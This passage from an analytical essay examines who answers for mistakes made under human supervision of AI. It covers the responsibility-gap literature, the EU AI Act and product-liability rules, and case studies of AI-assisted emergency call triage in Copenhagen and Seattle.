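A search drone films people in their gardens as well as lost hikers, which raises serious privacy concerns. One solution is to blur faces and bodies before storing the images, but this could destroy the evidence needed to find out why the software overlooked someone. It would be better to encrypt the originals, let only investigators open them, and delete them after a fixed period if nothing has gone wrong. TRL, a British transport research company, lists similar requirements for driving recorders: a defined storage period, access for authorised parties, and protection of personal data. The drone's images could still leak, which is a good reason not to keep them longer than necessary.

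Companies may also refuse to hand over records that reveal trade secrets. But investigators can often do without the source code. In the drone case, they needed only a running copy of the software and the freedom to change its inputs. The supplier could keep the copy on its own computers and let investigators choose the tests under a confidentiality agreement. They would also need proof that the copy was the version that flew, and a cryptographic code for the software, stored in the decision record, could provide it. Security is a harder objection because secrecy is often a system's first line of defence, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge.

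A detailed record can also make an inquiry less fair. People who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. The more data a record contains, the more likely something in it will look like an obvious warning afterwards. Investigators can reduce this bias by having other supervisors judge the same screens without knowing the outcome, as in the drone case. They could also mix in screens from searches that went well, so the reviewers don't assume every case contains a mistake.

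A record of every click can feel like surveillance to staff. If managers use it to punish people, supervisors may start opening panels just so the record shows they did, and may stop reporting mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Aviation has addressed a similar problem with confidential reporting. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. NASA suits this role because it has no power to punish pilots. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

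Hospitals use similar arrangements. *Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* describes software in which only investigators can read an investigation, and even they cannot change the original report. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

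An emergency service could keep near-miss reports confidential and reserve identifiable records for formal inquiries into deaths and serious injuries. Confidentiality can't extend to every case, because a court or tribunal has to know whose conduct it is judging. The service would have to tell staff in advance which reports are confidential, because a supervisor who reports a mistake in confidence and later finds her report in a disciplinary file is unlikely to report another.

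## Who answers for a mistake made under supervision

Blaming someone for a harm is fair only if she knew, or should have known, what was happening and had enough control to prevent it. Seeing an AI system's reasoning can help a supervisor understand what is happening, but it doesn't give her more control over it.

### What a display does to an excuse

The triage software gave a man with chest pain a low priority because of an old note about anxiety. If the dispatcher's screen shows only the priority, she has a good excuse for accepting it. If it also shows "history of anxiety" as the main reason, a tribunal may think she should have questioned the priority, even if she had no time to read the reason. An explanation can therefore weaken her excuse without helping her. A false explanation, however, strengthens her excuse. If the screen gives normal breathing as the reason and she checks the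 man's breathing, she has done what anyone could expect, and whoever supplied the explanation is more to blame.

An operator's control over an AI system's decisions depends on more than the information on her screen. If she needs a manager's approval to change a priority the system has set, and the manager doesn't answer, she knows about the mistake but can't correct it. Showing her more detail would only make it look as though she could have corrected it.

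What a supervisor should have known depends on what a careful supervisor would have noticed, and even careful supervisors miss many mistakes. Suppose they miss 27%, as the 131 students in the vehicle task did with the detailed display. Suppose also that careless supervisors miss 80%, and that one supervisor in ten is careless. If 1,000 supervisors each face one mistake, 243 careful ones and 80 careless ones will miss it, so about three quarters of those who miss it are careful. A tribunal therefore can't infer carelessness from a single miss, and needs evidence of how the supervisor usually worked.

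### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody meets both conditions for responsibility. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manual how it will behave, so she has control and answers for the result. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer answers. But a learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from camera images which ground is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm but could not foresee what the rover would learn on Mars.

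Adding a supervisor does not always help. According to Matthias, people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. A pathologist could check every diagnosis, but the machine is needed only where none is available. A good display can give the supervisor more of the machine's information, but it can't make a person faster. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap.

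Some philosophers deny that the responsibility gap is a problem. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses one such argument, by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think the same can hold for AI, provided its makers reduce the risk, both overall and to each person, as far as technically feasible.

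Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that nobody will be to blame for some harms, but object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. Engineers and courts broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge but not yet on what it means for AI. If engineers alone set the standard, they may honestly conclude that none of them is ever at fault. Courts have faced this problem in medicine and have become less willing to let doctors' opinion alone decide what counts as malpractice.

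Another reply is that a manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour may be to blame for that decision, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular crash. Matthias objects that statistics about a machine's performance don't guarantee that it won't make errors. This is true, but an organisation can be at fault without knowing which case will go wrong. If a hospital knows that its tool misses 3% of brain haemorrhages, it can't tell which ones the tool will miss, but it can expect about 30 misses in every 1,000 and should have a plan for finding them. This reply works well for systems that stop learning before they enter service, because the organisation can test the exact version it will use, but Matthias's argument is stronger for systems that keep learning.

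Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that there are four gaps, with different causes:

- Culpability: nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- Moral accountability: people can't explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- Public accountability: citizens can't get an explanation of a public body's decision.
- Active responsibility: the people who build or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or unable or unwilling to fulfil it.

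Explanations seem most useful for closing the two accountability gaps, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider them neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the problem as a whole. Experts may understand a complex system only long after the harm, so explanations are not sufficient. Nor are they necessary, since a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the deaths it causes even if no one can explain its choice of target.

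Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, also think people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and know enough about what the system does. They imagine a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer watches the video, sees no weapon and takes no action, without needing to know why the system erred. But she can do this only because she has independent evidence and time to look at it.

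### Blaming the nearest person

When nobody is clearly to blame for a harm, people may look for a scapegoat. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that they often choose the person closest to the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

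One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Headlines blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. But although the automated system had the right information, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full.

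Rules can produce the same effect. Elish discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people after the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

As a counterexample, Elish describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. After certain commands, it released radiation while its screen indicated that it had not, so technicians repeated the dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries and that the technicians had no sign of the fault except patients' reports of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island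 knew that something was wrong but had too little information to fix it. The comparison suggests that people readily blame a supervisor who could see part of the problem, so a display that reveals a fault without offering a remedy may expose her to more blame than having no display.

Elish studied a few famous accidents and how the public perceived them, so her work doesn't show how often courts blame the wrong person. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, though they could still have received more blame than they deserved.

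### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, have tried to define the kind of control that makes blame fair. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and would act differently if those reasons were different. Suppose a dispatch system gives calls from one district high priority because most past calls from there were serious. It may usually be right, but it tracks the address instead of the emergency. If a healthy caller from that district reported a lost cat, the system would still treat the call as urgent. Changing one input at a time, as the ambulance service did to test its explanations, can reveal this failure.

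Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for it. This person need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a manager who gave one supervisor the work of three may be to blame for a missed warning.

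The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for what it does. If programmers know the limits but assume users are responsible, while users accept responsibility but overestimate the system, nobody meets this condition. Displays and training can help by teaching users where the system fails.

This account of meaningful human control leaves open whose reasons a system should track, and a weapon that carries out an unlawful order would satisfy both of its conditions. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity in the concept, and Liu and Xu report that it still has no generally accepted definition. The concept is therefore too vague to serve as a legal test, but investigators can still ask what the system responded to, who understood its limits, and whether that person expected to answer for it.

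### The prosecution in Tempe

After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Arizona prosecuted only the safety driver. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was charged with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers claimed that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber's staff while a television programme was playing (Fox News, 2023). Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether this was true.

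She largely meets the two conditions for fair blame. She knew that her job was to watch the road, and an attentive driver could have stopped in time, so she is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. But Uber had made it harder for her to stay attentive by cutting its crews and rarely checking on its drivers.

Tracking had also failed, since the software could not identify that Herzberg was walking across the road. As for tracing, the people who decided to delay emergency braking understood that decision best, but they relied on the driver to deal with its consequences. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. An accident investigation can divide causes this way, but a criminal court must decide whether a particular defendant committed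 a particular crime.

The evidence about her was also much easier to understand. Within days, television channels were repeatedly showing a video of her looking down just before the crash. Elish describes how coverage soon turned to the driver and how Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. The NTSB published its preliminary findings about the software two months later. Uber's failures consisted of many decisions made by different people over many months, which a single video could not show.

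### Does visible reasoning put the blame in the right place?

Supporters of transparency think it would correct this imbalance. If investigators can see why a system made a decision, they can trace a fault to the people who caused it, and a developer can't use the system's complexity to avoid blame. Transparency can also protect supervisors. Liu and Xu argue that responsibilities become clearer if people can prove that they exercised reasonable control at the critical stages. A dispatcher could use a saved copy of her screen to show that the software displayed a false reason, or that the warning appeared after the ambulance had left.

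Critics reply that transparency can shift responsibility to people with little power. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), argue that it burdens individuals with finding and interpreting information. If nobody has the power to change the system, disclosure achieves little. They recommend examining the whole arrangement of people and technology, not just the inside of the software.

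In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also thinks the policies make matters worse by giving a false sense of security and letting governments and vendors use flawed systems while the supervisor takes the blame. He wants public bodies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed supervision works, before they introduce the algorithm.

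The critics' concern applies to an American law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. It makes sense for a simple tool that cites a guideline the doctor can look up. But if doctors rarely review the reasons, the exemption removes a check on the manufacturer without adding an effective check by the doctor.

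Both sides describe real effects, which depend largely on who receives the information. An investigator with a full record and the power to question the developer can use the information to trace a fault to its source, while a supervisor who gets it during a shift mainly takes on a duty to read it. Green's demand for evidence is the most useful part of the criticism, because an organisation that has measured how many mistakes its supervisors catch can't later claim it expected them to catch everything.

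### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a visible AI recommendation affects whom people blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting it and giving standard care did not similarly protect doctors.

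In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain haemorrhage or lung cancer. In the haemorrhage case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI tool had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the tool had missed it too. In the cancer case, the figures were about 79% and 64%.

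A radiologist who rejects a correct alert is thus in a much worse position before a jury than one whose tool missed the same bleed. She could protect herself by accepting every alert, but this would undermine her independent judgement and send healthy patients for unnecessary tests. In the haemorrhage case, participants were more lenient when they learned how many of the tool's alerts were false. Courts could therefore make jurors' judgements fairer by telling them the tool's error rates, which matter more here than its reasons for a single alert.

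Participants in both studies read short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors. The results show how people react when a doctor disagrees with AI, but they can't predict the verdict in a real trial.

### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, software is high-risk if it classifies emergency calls, prioritizes the dispatch of police, fire or ambulance crews, or triages emergency patients. The Act divides duties for these systems between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

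The provider has to build in automatic logging and make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how humans will oversee it. The provider also has to design the system so that people can supervise it effectively, including by disregarding or reversing its output.

The deployer has to follow the instructions and assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents. It also has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

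A person affected by a decision may also have a right to an explanation. This right applies if the deployer relied on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the person in a way that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An ambulance service would not have to explain how the model works internally. It is unclear whether relatives could use this right after a patient's death.

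None of these duties falls on an employee who supervises the system. This is a sensible protection against the moral crumple zone, because an organisation cannot meet its duties under the Act by appointing a supervisor who lacks the time or authority to intervene. But the Act does not stop an employer from disciplining the supervisor or a prosecutor from charging her under national law. It also does not explicitly require evidence of how many mistakes supervisors catch, which Green would demand.

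The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency-call triage, and to August 2028 for AI in products subject to certain EU safety laws. Until the duties apply, an emergency service that wants these protections has to write them into its contracts.

### Compensation without blame

Victims may need compensation even when nobody deserves blame. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which explicitly covers software, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026.

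Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This is difficult if all the evidence is on the manufacturer's computers. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

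The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the directive's preamble, this covers products that lack legally required logging equipment. If technical complexity still makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

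For almost a year after the directive begins to apply, claimants will be unable to rely on breaches of the AI Act's postponed duties. Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. An emergency service should keep records for much longer in any case that ended in death or serious injury.

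Under the directive, if a defect and someone else's mistake, such as a supervisor's, together cause harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the other person. In the United States, a manufacturer can instead owe only its share. In Florida in 2019, a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides Leon after its driver reached for a dropped phone. In 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

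The directive does not cover every mistake. An ambulance service that overloads its dispatchers is not a manufacturer, so a victim would have to sue it under national rules on negligence or public liability. The European Commission proposed a law to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against relying on compensation alone, because a company that treats payouts as a cost of business may have little reason to explain or prevent the next accident.

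### Dividing the duties

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who oversee single decisions as they happen, people who look for patterns across many decisions and improve the system, and people who enforce laws and contracts. For example, a radiologist can correct one report, but someone else has to notice that the tool's performance has declined over several months. The table below divides the work similarly. The laws described above already impose some of these duties, and the rest are recommendations.

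| | Developer | Deploying organisation | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Test whether explanations are faithful; disclose known limits | Measure how many mistakes supervisors catch; set safe workloads | Learn how the system typically fails |
| During use | Provide a working override; warn about new faults | Give supervisors time and authority; look for patterns | Check decisions as trained; report when this is impossible |
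| After a mistake | Disclose evidence; repair the system | Preserve the record; explain the decision to those affected | Give an honest account |
| Blame is fair if | It hid or ignored a fault | It relied on supervision that it should have known could not work | She had the information, time and authority to act, and carelessly failed to |

The deploying organisation has the most control over whether supervision can work, because it chooses the system, the staffing and the procedures. The supervisor also has a duty to report impossible conditions, but she needs a practical way to do it during a shift. The organisation could give her two buttons, "Accepted after checking" and "Accepted without checking". On a night with too many calls, the second button would let her keep sending ambulances without claiming checks she had no time to make. If half of the night's decisions carried that label,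 the organisation could no longer claim that a person had reviewed them all.

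## Emergency calls and disaster response in practice

Copenhagen's ambulance service and Seattle's fire department have both used AI from the Danish company Corti to alert dispatchers during live emergency calls. Copenhagen used it to look for patients in cardiac arrest, and a randomised trial measured whether the alerts made a difference. Seattle uses it to look for callers who can wait, and has published no results.

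### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, chest compressions by a bystander can keep the person alive until an ambulance arrives. The caller may not realise what has happened, so the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description and explain how to do compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help in Copenhagen, where the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics who handle about 130,000 emergency calls a year.

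The software transcribes the conversation and passes the text to a classifier. Every second, it recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest from everything said so far, and it alerts the dispatcher when that probability passes a fixed threshold.

In an earlier study, the same group ran the software on past calls. It detected 84.1% of the cardiac arrests, about 10 percentage points more than the dispatchers had, and did not flag 97.3% of the other calls. Its performance was almost the same on the 169,049 live calls it processed between September 2018 and December 2019, although models often do worse in live use.

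| Live calls | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests detected | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The result in the last row looks poor for such accurate software because cardiac arrests are rare, at about 66 in 10,000 calls. The software flags 56 of those 66, but it also flags 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, which adds about 258 false alarms.

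### What the alerts changed

In the trial, a computer randomly decided whether the dispatcher would see each alert. Blomberg and colleagues then compared the calls in which the patient really had suffered a cardiac arrest, excluding some, such as those where someone had already started compressions.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
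| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started compression instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Seeing the alert made almost no difference to how quickly dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest. They took an average of 20 seconds after a visible alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared.

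The trial does not prove that the alerts were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition, calculated from these figures, runs from about 2 percentage points worse to about 7 points better. At the upper end, the alerts would have prevented most of the misses. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point gain, but a gain that large turned out to be impossible because dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these cases without an alert.

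That high starting point also helps explain why dispatchers did not recognise more cardiac arrests even though the software was better at detecting them. Dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of cardiac arrests across all live calls, but the trial included only calls that the software had flagged. These were probably the easier ones, in which the caller's words made the problem fairly clear to a person as well. Dispatchers got no alert in the harder calls that the software missed.

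Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, since about 82% of those in the trial were false. The alert was a conspicuous message on the main screen, but a dispatcher who doubted it couldn't see which of the caller's words had triggered it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the tool as an example of AI that doesn't explain its predictions.

The trial did not test whether showing dispatchers the reasons for an alert would have helped. Quoting the caller's words, such as "he's making snoring noises", might have reminded a dispatcher that a person in cardiac arrest can still gasp or snore. She could read the quote in a second or two and ask a follow-up question. But the software might also find alarming phrases in the calls it wrongly flagged, so the quotes could make false alarms more convincing.

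Dispatchers could learn even less from a missing alert. The servers were too small, and the software failed to process about a quarter of all calls during the trial. Dispatchers did not know whether it was running on a given call, so the lack of an alert could mean either that it had found nothing suspicious or that it was not processing the call. A status light would have shown them whether it was running.

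### Should dispatchers simply have obeyed?

If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 (2.7%) more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional cardiac arrest recognised. This could be reasonable on a quiet night, because an unrecognised cardiac arrest is so often fatal, but on a busy night the extra ambulances might delay help for other patients.

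Blomberg and colleagues think dispatchers need more training and more confidence in the software, though they also want it to produce fewer false alarms. More confidence on its own is a doubtful goal, because dispatchers would follow more of the false alarms, and automation bias could lead them to relax when no alert appears.

The trial's instructions told dispatchers who accepted an alert to send an ambulance and a doctor at once. Instead of doing this or ignoring the alert, dispatchers could ask again whether the patient was awake and breathing normally. At ten seconds per question, following up all 5,242 alerts in the trial would have taken about 15 hours over 16 months. Nobody knows how many of the 54 missed cases this would have caught, but trying it would have taken far fewer resources than sending an ambulance every time.

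### How Seattle came to use live prompts

The Seattle Fire Department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019. At first it used the AI only to review completed calls, according to Beekman's (2026) Seattle Times investigation, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. Staff could check only a small percentage of calls by hand, while the software could check far more to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. A software mistake at this stage could not delay an ambulance, because the call was already over.

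In December 2023 the department began using the AI during live calls. The AI now monitors every 911 medical call and displays a message when it classifies a caller as suitable for a nurse line. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told the city council that the message depends on the caller's words, pace and tone. It is not public whether the message gives the dispatcher any reasons.

The nurse line is a call centre in Texas that Seattle's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), has run for the city since 2022. According to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, its nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. AMR normally pays a penalty if its ambulances don't arrive within a set time. In 2022 the fire department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from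 these limits, and the city stopped tracking how long they take.

A wrong alert in Copenhagen could send an unneeded ambulance, whereas a wrong prompt in Seattle can put a seriously ill person in a queue that the city doesn't monitor.

Pamela Hogan's case shows how badly a transfer to the nurse line can go. Hogan, who was 71, called 911 in 2022, more than a year before the live prompts began, and the dispatcher transferred her. She called back several times and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, but she never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

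Some accounts confuse this timeline. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, links the software to delayed responses and a wrongful-death lawsuit. If the lawsuit is the one over Hogan's death, that link is wrong. Such mistakes can misdirect blame, because what mattered in her case was a person's decision to make a transfer and a contract that allowed an unlimited wait.

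### What a 32% rise means

In a 2024 press release from Corti, the fire department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the AI with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. After The Seattle Times began asking questions, the department corrected the figure to 32%. A spokesperson for Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

Neither figure comes from a controlled trial. The nurse line was still fairly new when the prompts began, so dispatchers might have used it more anyway. Even if the AI caused the whole increase, the figure doesn't show whether the extra transfers were good decisions.

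Suppose dispatchers used to transfer 100 callers a month, of whom 5 urgently needed an ambulance. With the prompts, they transfer 132. If the extra 32 callers need ambulances at the same rate, one or two more people a month face a dangerous wait. If the AI is now recommending transfer for riskier cases and 15% of the extra callers urgently need an ambulance, the monthly total almost doubles, from 5 to nearly 10. The share of all transferred callers who need one rises only from 5% to about 7%, so staff might not notice without careful records.

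Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that the prompts had also failed at their original purpose, which was to make dispatchers more consistent in how often they used the nurse line. One possible reason is that dispatchers who already liked the nurse line followed the prompts and the others ignored them. If one dispatcher transfers 5% of callers and another 15%, and both increase their transfers by 32%, the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to about 13.

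Sayre was still positive and said the next step was to use the AI for more serious calls. He appears to be the Michael R. Sayre who co-authored the Copenhagen trial, which had already found that accurate alerts do not necessarily improve dispatchers' decisions. Seattle has even less evidence for such an expansion, because it has published nothing on how accurate its prompts are or what happened to the callers.

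### The department's defence and the council's questions

The fire department's main defence is that its dispatchers decide. They can ignore any prompt without penalty, and if they do nothing, the caller stays in the ordinary 911 process. Corti also says it supports dispatchers' judgement rather than replacing it. Scoggins argues that the department has limited crews while calls are growing rapidly. It received 197,926 calls in 2025, so sending ambulances to people with minor problems can leave others waiting. On privacy, Corti says it is not allowed to use Seattle's calls to train its models for other customers.

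The dispatchers' authority is a stronger safeguard than a right to cancel a transfer that the software has already begun. But it helps only if they can tell which prompts are wrong. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms also had full authority to disagree. Seattle's dispatchers also have little chance to learn from their mistakes, because a caller who goes to the nurse line leaves the city's system. Unless the caller rings back, the dispatcher may never find out that the transfer was wrong.

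In September 2026, the council's public safety committee questioned the department about the prompts and the nurse line. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that councilmember Rob Saka wanted people involved from end to end. Yet Scoggins acknowledged that the department does not track callers after the transfer and said this was up to AMR. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, replied that residents who call 911 don't make this distinction and want to know whether help is coming and when.

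Kettle wants the city to track how long nurse-ordered ambulances take and to consider setting time limits. Some other cities with nurse lines do both. Seattle would have to negotiate these changes with AMR, which signed a new five-year contract in 2025. They would make the nurse line safer whether or not the AI stayed in use, but they would not show which delays had followed an AI prompt. To learn that, the city would have to link each prompt to the dispatcher's decision and the caller's outcome.

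In May 2026, the department had no figures to share on whether the AI had improved outcomes for callers. In September, officials told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the prompts, but they did not immediately give details. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary produced partly with AI, reports that in November the evaluation still had no published results or timetable.

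### The warning from 2019

In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the department that AI could treat callers differently based on traits such as race and gender, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, a reprint of a Seattle Times story. She recommended several safeguards, including a plan for sharing details with the public. The department apparently did almost nothing about them.

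Her memo also covered accents and disabilities, as FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) notes. Software that responds to how people speak might misread a foreign accent or slurred speech if it was trained mostly on native speakers. Slurred speech can be a symptom of a stroke, so such a mistake could divert someone who needs an ambulance at once.

No published evidence shows whether Seattle's prompts are biased. Some experts want the department to suspend the prompts until it has completed a public evaluation. According to NewsBreak's summary, the city replied that dispatchers make the final decisions and are trained to treat callers fairly. That training can't correct a bias the dispatchers are unable to see. A dispatcher might notice one odd prompt, but she would have to compare hundreds of calls to discover that callers with a certain accent get more prompts than others with the same symptoms.

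### Telling callers about the AI

Seattle does not tell 911 callers that AI is analysing what they say, and in June 2026 the fire department's website had no notice about it. The city's surveillance ordinance requires public review of some technologies that observe or analyse people, but the city had not assessed the prompts under it. Corti did publicly promote its work in Seattle. The Urbanist also found the tool listed among the city's completed AI pilots, but the listing described it as analysing non-emergency calls and gave residents no indication that AI was helping to decide who got an ambulance.

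Telling patients and relatives about the AI matters for accountability, although it can't help the dispatcher catch a wrong prompt. A patient or relative who doesn't know about the AI has no reason to ask what it recommended. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that people who are wrongly diverted have a right to know how it happened.

Other services nearby have been more open. Kitsap County's non-emergency line uses a bot named Ava, which introduces itself as an automated assistant. In an example from KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026), a caller is following a suspected drunk driver, and Ava flags a possible emergency and offers to transfer the call to a dispatcher. Ava has to disclose more than a silent prompt does because callers talk to it directly. The disclosure also helps callers, since a person who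 knows she is talking to a machine can insist on a dispatcher if it misunderstands her.

Snohomish County uses an AI assistant called Cora on live 911 calls, and the director of its 911 centre has spoken openly to journalists about it. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* describes how Cora helps dispatchers confirm they have collected all the necessary details. A prompt to ask one more question delays the dispatcher by a few seconds if it is wrong, and it is easier to check than a prompt to divert someone, because she knows whether she has asked the question.

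Seattle's fire department has adopted stricter rules for another Corti product. In August 2026 it began a trial of software that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) requires crews to tell patients about the software first and to switch it off if they object. The software links each piece of medical information to its source in the transcript, so the crew can check it quickly. Patients get more information and choice about this note-taking tool than callers get about a tool that influences whether they receive an ambulance.

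Even this notice is inaccurate. Its suggested wording promises that none of the patient's information will be stored outside the official medical record, but according to the same document, Corti stores and processes the data in its own cloud before deleting them.

When transferring a caller to the nurse line, the dispatcher has already judged that the problem isn't urgent. She could then say that the decision involved software and that the caller should ring 911 again if the symptoms get worse. Reading a notice to every 911 caller would be a bad idea, because even five seconds matter in a cardiac arrest. The city could publish everything else, including error rates and waiting times, on its website.

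### Two smaller cases

New Orleans uses AI to handle repeat calls about the same crash. A serious collision can prompt dozens of calls, and answering each one in full can delay callers with other emergencies. The main danger is that someone near the crash is calling about something else, such as a passer-by who has collapsed. Asking the caller would reveal this more reliably than any display on a dispatcher's screen, so such a system should always ask before it treats a call as a repeat, and it should transfer the call to a dispatcher if the caller doesn't answer clearly.

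In Craighead County, Arkansas, dispatchers noticed an AI system's wrong instruction and reported it for repair. This is how supervision should work, because correcting the system protects later callers as well as the current one. Dispatchers can readily catch a wrong instruction without knowing how the software works, because they can compare it with the procedures they already know. A poor judgement about how ill a caller is would be harder to catch, because no written procedure gives the right answer. One successful report is also little evidence of how many other mistakes went unnoticed.

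### Cameras and drones in disasters

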